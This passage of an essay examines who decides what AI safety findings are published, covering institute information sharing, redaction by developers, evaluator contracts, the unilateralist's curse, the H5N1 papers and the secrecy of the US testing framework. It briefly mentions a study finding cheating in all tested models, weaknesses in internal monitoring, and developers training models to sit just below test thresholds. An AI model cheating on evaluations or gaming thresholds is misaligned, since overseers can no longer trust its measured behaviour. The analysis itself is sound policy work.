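The hospital example becomes harder if the 300 large hospitals are American and the 100 small ones are abroad. Suppose a public warning would raise the risk at the small hospitals to 5% instead of 3%. The expected number of attacks would then rise from four to five, so publishing would do more harm than silence. But the expected number in the United States would fall from three to zero. An agency would therefore publish the warning if it counted only Americans, but not if it counted everybody.

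*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, by Lara Thurnherr, deals with this problem for government AI institutes. For each kind of information that would be useful to partner countries, Thurnherr asks whether it might reveal a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back from the network |
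|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute; standards for tests and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; test results for released models | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; company secrets |

None of the information in the first column would warn a partner country about a danger in a particular model. Thurnherr's explanation is reasonable. When the paper appeared in 2025, the institutes depended heavily on companies' cooperation, and a company might stop providing results if it saw them being shared abroad. Nobody would be safer if the institutes then lost access to new models. Thurnherr also allows for sharing some of the withheld material with individual trusted allies.

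The framework is based on what would benefit Britain and the United States, and people in other countries count mainly as possible sources of trust and useful research. Many of them can use a new model the day it is released, but their own institute can't advise them in time if it gets the test results only afterwards. The institute that ran the tests could send its partners a brief warning just before release, with the conclusion and any useful precautions but no scores or methods. This would still require the company's trust, but much less than sharing the full results would.

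The British and American institutes were more open about a Chinese model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes their joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline for making the model downloadable. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. In 41 tests with recent browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in.

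The decision to publish was probably easy. The institutes had no British or American company's secrets to protect, and anybody would soon be able to run the model, so a private warning would have missed most of the people at risk. The assessment also showed a foreign competitor trailing the leading American models, which may have made publication more attractive.

Song and colleagues argue that rival countries have a common interest in sharing some safety work, including risk thresholds and ways of evaluating risk, because no country benefits from AI accidents or from helping malicious actors. This is convincing when the threat is a terrorist group that might attack anyone, but less so for software flaws, which a government may want to use against another country before anyone repairs them. Mosk notes that since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products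 to a ministry within two days. The same rules forbid sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Allies can also lose access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 returned worldwide after the government lifted the order, but Mythos 5 went first to selected American organisations, while international Glasswing partners were still waiting.

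Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access and keep downloadable models in reserve. A guarantee that covered only warnings would require much less of the United States. When an American test found a danger to people in a partner country, officials there would learn at the same time as officials in Washington what was affected and what to do, but they wouldn't receive the method. A government that wanted to exploit the flaw would still have a reason to refuse to share warnings, because even a warning would prompt other countries to look for the flaw.

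## Who decides inside companies and research groups

For most safety information, the company that built the model decides what everyone else can read. The redaction laws described earlier limit this somewhat, but they apply to documents that the company itself writes and redacts.

Microsoft's framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models promises to publish each model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and while protecting commercially sensitive information. Both aims are reasonable, but together they could justify almost any omission someone at Microsoft wanted to make, and a reader couldn't tell which was the reason.

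In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the best overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Microsoft did fairly well on sharing evaluation results, with 75%, but the graders wanted more detail on its "ex ante criteria for redacting information", which are rules about what to cut, set before the company has a result to report.

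A company might, for example, commit to withholding any prompt that produced a hazardous answer until it has a fix, but never withholding a failure rate. Outsiders could check whether it had kept that commitment, whereas they could hardly ever show that a company had failed to take care.

The frameworks do better on who decides whether to launch a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on development and deployment decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. But these launch rules don't determine what to leave out of the report on a model.

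These scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many measures in such frameworks are voluntary, and cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently.

There is a case for leaving the decision to the developer, because its staff know the model best, see how people try to misuse it, and can act within an hour. Removing a server address from a report, for example, doesn't require a panel of experts. The developer's discretion is harder to defend when a cut would change what readers conclude about the model.

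### What outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators could correct a developer's account, but they usually work on the developer's terms. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper recommends non-disclosure agreements as one way to protect developers that give evaluators deeper access. It counts damage to a developer's reputation, if a model's worrying behaviour became public, among the security risks of such access. Such damage harms the developer, but it isn't a security risk, and a contract that treated it as one could block the findings the public most needs.

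Contracts can give a developer more or less control over what an evaluator publishes. A weak clause lets the developer read a draft, correct mistakes and request cuts, which the evaluator may refuse. A stronger clause lets it remove confidential information, which includes the test result if "confidential" covers everything the company hasn't made public. The strongest clause requires the developer's approval before anything is published, so the developer can block a report just by not replying.

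METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a broad right to make redactions when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, so readers had to trust OpenAI to use that right sparingly as well as trust the investigators to be honest.

In Stelling and colleagues' study, all 12 companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently. This doesn't show that any of them has suppressed a report. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, published its findings about weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI had already fixed that problem, and a written commitment would matter most when a bad result has no fix.

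A developer may not need to use its contractual powers to keep an embarrassing paragraph out of an evaluator's report. Few companies train models this large, and an evaluator that insists on publishing the paragraph may not get access to the next model. The evaluator may therefore leave it out of the first draft.

A fairer contract would list the permitted reasons for cuts before testing starts and give the developer a short deadline for requesting them. It would also let the evaluator disclose that there were cuts and whether they affected the conclusions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks evaluators to describe any legal, procedural or strategic limits on publication. It also asks which audiences received the results at each stage, and how the evaluators dealt with the risk that some evaluations went unreported. If an evaluator can't answer these questions, readers should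 assume that the developer approved the full text.

### The unilateralist's curse

Letting every evaluator and employee publish whatever they thought safe would also be risky, because the most optimistic person would in effect decide for the whole group. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

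The risk that someone publishes harmful information grows quickly with the number of people who hold it. Suppose each of *N* holders independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten holders and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

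None of these people has to be selfish or careless. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. But whether the information gets published depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when several people make one. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, one person acting alone publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50%.

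By the same arithmetic, useful information can stay secret. If all ten holders of a finding that is harmless to publish must agree to publish it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking publication dangerous, the finding stays secret 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Large companies often work similarly. If a paper needs approval from four departments and each wrongly refuses 10% of harmless papers, about 34% of harmless papers are never published.

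Sharing the decision reduces both risks:

| Rule for ten holders | Chance of publishing a dangerous finding | Chance of hiding a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can publish | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any one of them can block publication | Almost zero | 65% |
| One person decides for everybody | 10% | 10% |
| At least six must favour publication | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The figures in the last row are unrealistically good because they assume ten independent judgements. Colleagues who read the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 5% chance that the briefing misleads everyone, no voting rule can bring the error rate below 5%. Three people with different sources of information may therefore do better than ten from the same department.

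Bostrom and colleagues suggest several other remedies. The holders could pool what they know, although sharing the information may be what is in dispute. They could each become more cautious. In one version of the model, two holders do best if each acts only when the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error in the estimate, and with four holders the threshold rises to one standard deviation. They could also let one person decide, even if they choose that person by an arbitrary trait such as height.

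Letting the developer decide is like a rule that the tallest person in a group decides. It prevents the unilateralist's curse, in which an action is taken too often because any one member of a group can take it alone. But the tallest-person rule is neutral only if the tallest person has no bias towards or against acting, and a developer often has a product to sell, which can bias its decision.

The usual objection is that people who defied their colleagues have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, a point that the online post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. They reply that we may remember the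 successful rebels better than the failures. They also suggest that other pressures may once have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse usefully offset them.

That second reply applies to AI companies today. Confidentiality agreements, company shares and the wish to keep a job already discourage employees from publishing on their own, so adding a rule against it could easily do harm. The case for restraint is stronger for independent researchers, who often gain credit by publishing first. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone an action would affect, and Ellsberg might have won that vote. A company can't poll the public about a secret, but it can include outsiders in the decision.

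### The bird flu papers

The best-known case of a shared decision about dangerous research began in 2011. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

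The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, to read both manuscripts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. The authors and journals could have published anyway, but they waited.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) that they judged the possible harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefits of full publication. The redacted papers would still warn the world that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so governments could prepare. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and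 bioethics*, accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work were a secondary concern for the board.

The government said it was setting up a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. In January 2012 the researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days. A February meeting at the World Health Organization led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries called for full publication.

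The board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it had revised manuscripts, new unpublished information about the virus and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, the board also recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

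The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the details could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage cooperation with other countries. To the minority, Fouchier's virus appeared to be as lethal as the original, so they thought his paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations soon.

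In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gives a more practical reason for the reversal, explaining that there was no good international system for sending the details to those who needed them and that no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012.

Both the manuscripts and the evidence had changed before the reversal, so it doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. But the first decision depended on a restricted channel that didn't exist. An AI developer that proposes to share a finding only with a trusted network should first find someone to run it.

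The board's members read the same text and questioned its authors, but still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. When experts are this divided, the voting rule determines the result. If publication had required unanimity, the six members who voted against Fouchier's paper could have blocked it.

The board published its vote and both sides' reasons without revealing experimental details, and a company's committee could do the same. It also complained that such questions should come up early in a research project, well before a manuscript is ready. That is another reason to settle the publication rules for an AI evaluation before running it.

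### Navaie's procedure

Navaie proposes a committee for every decision to restrict AI safety research, as part of a wider code of research practice. The committee can choose from four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Everyone gets the code, the evaluation software, the overall results, a summary of the main uncertainties and whatever data the law allows |
| L1: public with redactions | Everyone gets the material without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and the researchers record why |
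| L2: controlled access | Vetted outsiders get the sensitive material so they can try to repeat the result or break it |
| L3: delayed release | The public learns now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and gets it once the risk has fallen or protections are in place |

A developer can apply several levels to one report. In the earlier invented case, a model answered 60 of 400 dangerous chemistry requests, all 60 phrased in the same style. Publishing the failure rate without the phrasing would be L1, and giving the phrasing to outside testers would be L2. Promising to publish the phrasing after a fix would be L3. None of the levels allows permanent secrecy, although the condition for an L3 release might never be met.

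The committee must include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. For each restriction, its members complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the risk.
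4. Which level of disclosure applies.
5. The date or condition for considering wider release.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants secrecy.

The committee then publishes its members' names with the short log entry described earlier. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee considers the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

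The requirements increase with the importance of the research claim. The two lower tiers, T0 and T1, cover exploratory work and ordinary research claims. T2 covers claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and T3 covers claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy. T3 requires a permanent committee, similar to the ethics boards that review medical research. The committee must keep minutes, and its chair must attest that it acted in good faith.

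Nobody has tested this procedure. Navaie describes the wider code as a detailed proposal, not yet "a validated intervention". In a small trial of the code's scoring system, two people independently marked three published papers and agreed on 83% of 24 scores. This suggests that different people can apply the scoring system consistently, but it doesn't show that a committee would make good decisions about secrecy.

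The procedure also has no voting rule. If each of three members independently has a 10% chance of error, a majority vote will wrongly restrict 2.8% of safe findings and wrongly release 2.8% of dangerous ones. If all three must agree to restrict a finding, they will release about 27% of dangerous ones. Outsiders can object that the threat model doesn't justify a restriction, but the log doesn't have to include the threat model. Publishing a one-sentence version of it would help them appeal.

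The most doubtful part lets companies and research institutes replace the outside expert with their internal safety team when the necessary expertise is proprietary. Claims in T2 and T3 still need a named external reviewer, so this allowance applies in full only to the lower tiers. But the committee's safety reviewer has to be independent only of the study, so everyone on a T1 committee could have the same employer.

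An internal team knows the system, can meet the same day and adds no one who might leak the material. Many of its members probably care more about safety than about sales, but they may own company shares, and their manager may be responsible for the launch. The allowance for internal teams also applies when the expertise is proprietary, which is often when a company has the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy.

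A company could also avoid outside review by putting a claim in too low a tier. Navaie anticipates this and proposes a lottery to select claims for independent checking. But the lottery covers only T2 and T3, so it would miss a claim the company labelled T1.

Bad results don't fit the tiers well, because the tiers seem designed for research papers about safety methods. A finding that a model is dangerous isn't a claim that some method reduces risk. If the company doesn't use it to justify a decision, the finding may not count as T3 either. It would be safer to require an outside member whenever a restriction covers a bad result, whatever the result's tier.

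Proprietary information needn't prevent this. The outsider could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the document in a room at the company's offices and use a temporary account that records every file they open. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists precautions like these, some of which are routine in other industries.

### Outside readers and whistleblowers

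A company that won't give outsiders a vote can still let one of them read the unredacted document and tell the public whether the redactions are fair. The reviewer might report that there were 14 redactions, nine to prevent misuse, four to protect trade secrets and one to protect an employee's privacy, and that none of them changes the conclusions. If the reviewer thinks two of the misuse redactions only hide a mistake, the public should learn that too, even if the text stays secret.

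In August 2025 xAI wrote in its revised framework that it "may" give unredacted versions of its publications to vetted outside testers or government agencies, which leaves the choice to xAI. Stelling and colleagues found that the revision also dropped an earlier commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards.

A reviewer can check a random sample of redactions instead of every one. Navaie proposes random spot checks of research materials, and the same idea would work for redactions. If a company makes 100 redactions and 20 are unjustified, a reviewer who examines ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The company must not choose the ten, and preferably should not choose the reviewer.

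Employees may know about omissions that no reviewer would notice, such as a test that was left out of the report. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, while seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. In its framework, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation and allowed them to take complaints about the executive in charge to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic published a new version of the framework during the study, so these details may have changed.

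Internal whistleblowing channels mainly deal with breaches of company policy. If the policy requires only "care" in redacting information, an employee who sees a redaction that hides a failure may have no breach to report. Fixed criteria for redaction would therefore make whistleblowing more useful.

A good channel for complaints also reduces the unilateralist's curse. An employee who is alone in thinking a finding should be public can take the whole document to a board member or regulator, who can get a second opinion without releasing it. An employee who can complain only to the executive who approved the cut has more reason to leak the document.

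### Proving that a document hasn't changed

A company can also make it hard to rewrite a secret document later. It does this by publishing a hash of the document, as some evaluators already do for their test questions:

1. The company finishes its report and adds a long random string of characters.
2. It runs the file through a standard public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters.
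3. It publishes the code with the date, and keeps the report and the random string secret.
4. When it eventually releases both, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the codes.

If the company has changed even a comma, the codes won't match. Finding a different report that produces the same code is practically impossible.

The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the company commits only to how many of 400 dangerous requests its model answered. Without the string, anyone could compute the code for each of the 401 possible values in under a second and see which one matched.

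For a partly redacted report, the company can publish a separate code for each paragraph, using a different random string each time. Readers can check the public paragraphs immediately and the others when the company releases them. The codes also show how many paragraphs are missing.

*Evaluation Cards* mentions such commitments as a way to support trust when evaluators can't release everything. One example is a hash of a secret research plan, which the evaluators can later use to prove that they didn't change the plan after seeing the results. Navaie also proposes that researchers publish hashes of the files they release, so that an auditor can confirm that they have the original version.

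A hash doesn't show that a report is true or force a company to release it. A dishonest company could write one flattering report and one honest one, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the flattering one. A numbered public list with a title and review date for every hash would make the missing report obvious. Someone outside the company should also keep a sealed copy of each report, because a hash is useless if the company deletes the file.

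In the chemistry case, managers learned of the bad result five weeks before launch and kept the launch date. If the company published a hash of the full report on launch day, it couldn't later release a version in which the managers learned of the result after launch and pass it off as the original.

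## When governments decide what the public may know

If companies have too much at stake to judge their own bad results, a government could decide for them. Officials have no AI product to sell and, unlike outside reviewers, they can give companies orders. But officials have their own secrets and interests, and in 2026 the American government withheld a good deal of information about how it tests AI models.

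### What officials know and what they may want to hide

Governments know things about attackers that companies don't. An intelligence agency that had learned which laboratory method a terrorist group was missing could tell an evaluator to cut that method from a report and publish the rest. Without that help, the evaluator would have to guess what to cut. Some tests also depend on secret material. In Gold's CNN article *'It feels like early COVID'*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

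A government can also combine what several companies know. Suppose each of five developers bans two accounts for asking about the same rare toxin. Each company could be seeing a coincidence, but an agency that gets all five reports would see that ten accounts had asked, which makes a plot likely.

Unlike company executives, elected governments answer to voters, but voters can only judge the decisions they hear about. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, four days after the government refused to release any part of its framework for reviewing AI models.

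An official who cleared a model that later helped an attacker could be embarrassed by the test results and would have much the same reason as the developer to keep them quiet, even though the classification order bans classifying information to hide embarrassment. Governments also want their own country's companies to win, so they may publicise the faults of foreign models and say little about those of domestic ones.

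The most serious conflict arises when a government can use a security flaw for its own attacks. America's National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks as well as helping to defend American ones, so a flaw that endangers the public may be useful to it. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Windows to itself for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool the agency had built to exploit it. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a fix, attackers used the stolen tool in WannaCry, which disrupted organisations around the world, including many English hospitals.

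According to Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, an executive order of 2 June lets the NSA's director decide when to share the government's assessments of AI models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers. An agency that hoped to use a model's abilities against another country would have a reason to share less.

### The American record in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre. It became CAISSI after the government adopted the term "Super Intelligence". On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement disappeared from its website within days. Gold's unnamed sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order.

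President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It called for a classified method of deciding which models are powerful enough to review and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to those models.

A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that this, too, came from unnamed sources. Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. In August, Khanna, a Democratic congressman, sent the Commerce Department a list of questions, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), asking it to justify the pause.

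An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), goes too far in describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The website of NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists several publications since June, including draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. It also lists assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

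The list includes no new assessment devoted to an American model, but that gap began before the reported instruction. Every individual model it lists as assessed since CAISI got its name in June 2025 is Chinese. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the centre published joint tests with Britain of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The pause may therefore have exempted Chinese models, ended quietly, or applied only to reports unknown outside the government. Rivalry with China doesn't fully explain the pause, since Khanna complained that CAISI was also refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

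The same Associated Press story, citing two unnamed former officials with knowledge of the discussions, says that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money and influence. The centre has no permanent director to resist pressure or ask for funds. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

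Officials finished the testing framework at the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said that only participating companies would get the details. Two days after the Axios report, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access to a model.

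| Subject | What outsiders can check | What depends on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's notice about testing agreements | It disappeared from the website in May | The White House asked for the deletion |
| CAISI's model reports | NIST's list since June has assessments of Chinese models only | Officials ordered a pause |
| The centre's independence | It has only an acting director | Officials asked its staff to report informally to the White House |
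| The testing framework | The June order calls for it, and the government has since refused to release it | Only participating companies would see it |

Supporters of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document is still changing. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replies that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This is like publishing a test's method while keeping its questions secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it, but knowing which office runs the test would not help it cheat.

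Secrecy also makes other people's safety work harder. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework, argues that companies and evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. They may duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side expects the other to fill.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, has been trying to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government programme in which companies share information about software flaws.

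Protect Democracy wanted a fast answer because developers release new models so often that the information could soon be out of date. The agencies had ten days to decide whether to fast-track the request. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau didn't reply in time, and the White House science office told Protect Democracy to send the request another way. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September.

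Two weeks later it narrowed the request to four categories of records. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. They had found 30 records (60 pages) and were withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post based on the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

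The letter came with a *Vaughn index*, named after a 1973 court case. The index describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it, so that the requester can challenge the withholding without having read the records.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
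| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

FOIA's Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information. According to the letter, disclosure risks "grave damage." But according to the complaint, a White House official told reporters on 3 August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." If the framework was unclassified then, the exemption applies only if someone classified it later. The classification order allows this even after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and at a senior official's direction. The official may also have been speaking imprecisely, or may have meant only part of the framework.

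**Exemption 3** covers information that another law protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with it. It isn't obvious that the Act covers procedures the government wrote or a list of approved customers.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential business information. The government says it took the names of trusted partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. This is a plausible reason to withhold the names, though a customer may not object to being named.

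**Exemption 5** covers certain internal communications, including legal advice, advice to the president and discussions before a decision. It applies much more clearly to a draft order than to a finished framework that officials have shown to companies. The protection for presidential communications can extend to final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated well beyond the president's advisers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for open government, complains that agencies routinely use the exemption for internal discussions to hide embarrassing information they are free to release.

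Outsiders can learn quite a lot from the index, even though it reveals none of the text. The framework is only seven pages long. The government was already approving trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so it must have made the first choices under earlier rules or none. The only record it identified on the legal basis was a draft of the June order, and it listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy can now ask whether those terms exist. As the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explains, an agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it has any records, in which case it lists none.

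### What a judge can check

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Congress added this "foreseeable harm" standard in 2016. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) cites the standard, along with an agency's duty to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

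Like the first part of the harm test, the standard requires the agency to connect a particular disclosure to a particular harm. It doesn't require the agency to compare that harm with the benefits of publication. An agency can avoid the standard by showing that another law forbids disclosure, which makes Exemption 3 especially useful to the government here.

The Office of the National Cyber Director's *ONCD 2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) answers "Yes" when asked whether the office's reply letters confirm that it considered foreseeable harm. A sentence in a letter isn't much evidence of careful thought, though, and the answer would be different for each part of these records:

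- *The steps of the review.* The June order already describes the main ones, so it is hard to see how an attacker would gain from the rest.
- *The thresholds.* Developers might train models to stay just below them, which is a reason to cut those lines from the framework.
- *The trusted partners.* Thieves could use the names to decide whose accounts to break into for early access to a model. Most of that danger ends when the model goes on general release, so the government could publish the names then, unless they are also commercially confidential.

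On this analysis, it is hard to justify either withholding all 60 pages or releasing them all at once. The government says it can't reasonably separate any part of the records. A court would have to take that partly on trust or look at the pages.

A judge can do either. Government agencies must show that an exemption applies, and they usually try to do so with sworn statements. The D.C. Circuit (2025) repeats the rule that such statements are enough if they are reasonably specific, they fit the exemption, and there is no contrary evidence or evidence of bad faith. The official's remark that the framework was unclassified could count as contrary evidence, but it is weak because the official was unnamed.

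A court can reject a vague explanation for withholding information. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), an intelligence office claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 for several passages. For some of them, the judge found that the office's index and sworn statement offered "little more than boilerplate language" and wasn't persuaded that either exemption applied.

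FOIA also lets a judge read disputed records in private (*in camera* inspection) and then order the release of some or all of the text. The requester sees nothing in the meantime. Judges tend to be reluctant to do this with classified records because they lack the agencies' knowledge of foreign threats and might not realise, for example, that an innocent-looking date could reveal a spy. But a judge could read 60 pages in an afternoon and needs no special expertise to notice that a paragraph about a programme's timetable contains no threshold.

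When a judge inspects a document in private, the government has another advantage, because its lawyers can explain why a passage is dangerous and the requester, who hasn't read it, can't reply. Independent technical advisers with security clearances could help the judge, as outside experts help a company's disclosure committee.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its post on 6 November. By then Protect Democracy had waited 84 days for a reply that contained an index but no documents, even though it had lawyers and had gone to court. Most requesters have no lawyer and do not go to court. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that one department took an average of 171 days to process simple requests. FOIA can eventually expose a bad decision,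 but it is too slow to warn people about a model they are using now. It also covers only agencies' records, so it can't be used to obtain a test report that never left a company.

Congress could get an answer faster by asking the government itself to separate public from secret information. In August, senators asked for an unclassified account of the administration's policy on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right made the broader request that the White House publish the framework, Semafor reported.

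### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on companies for early access to models, but it publishes much more. It lists work from July 2026 on weaknesses in companies' internal monitoring systems and a study that found cheating in all the models it tested. AISI sometimes reports on particular American products, and in one analysis it says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

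It aggregates or anonymises other results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described two models released six months apart without naming them. Experts took about ten minutes to find a general way past the first model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for the second's. Readers learn that safeguards can improve quickly, and attackers don't learn which model to try. But customers don't learn which model has the stronger safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards avoids the embarrassment that might have made it improve them.

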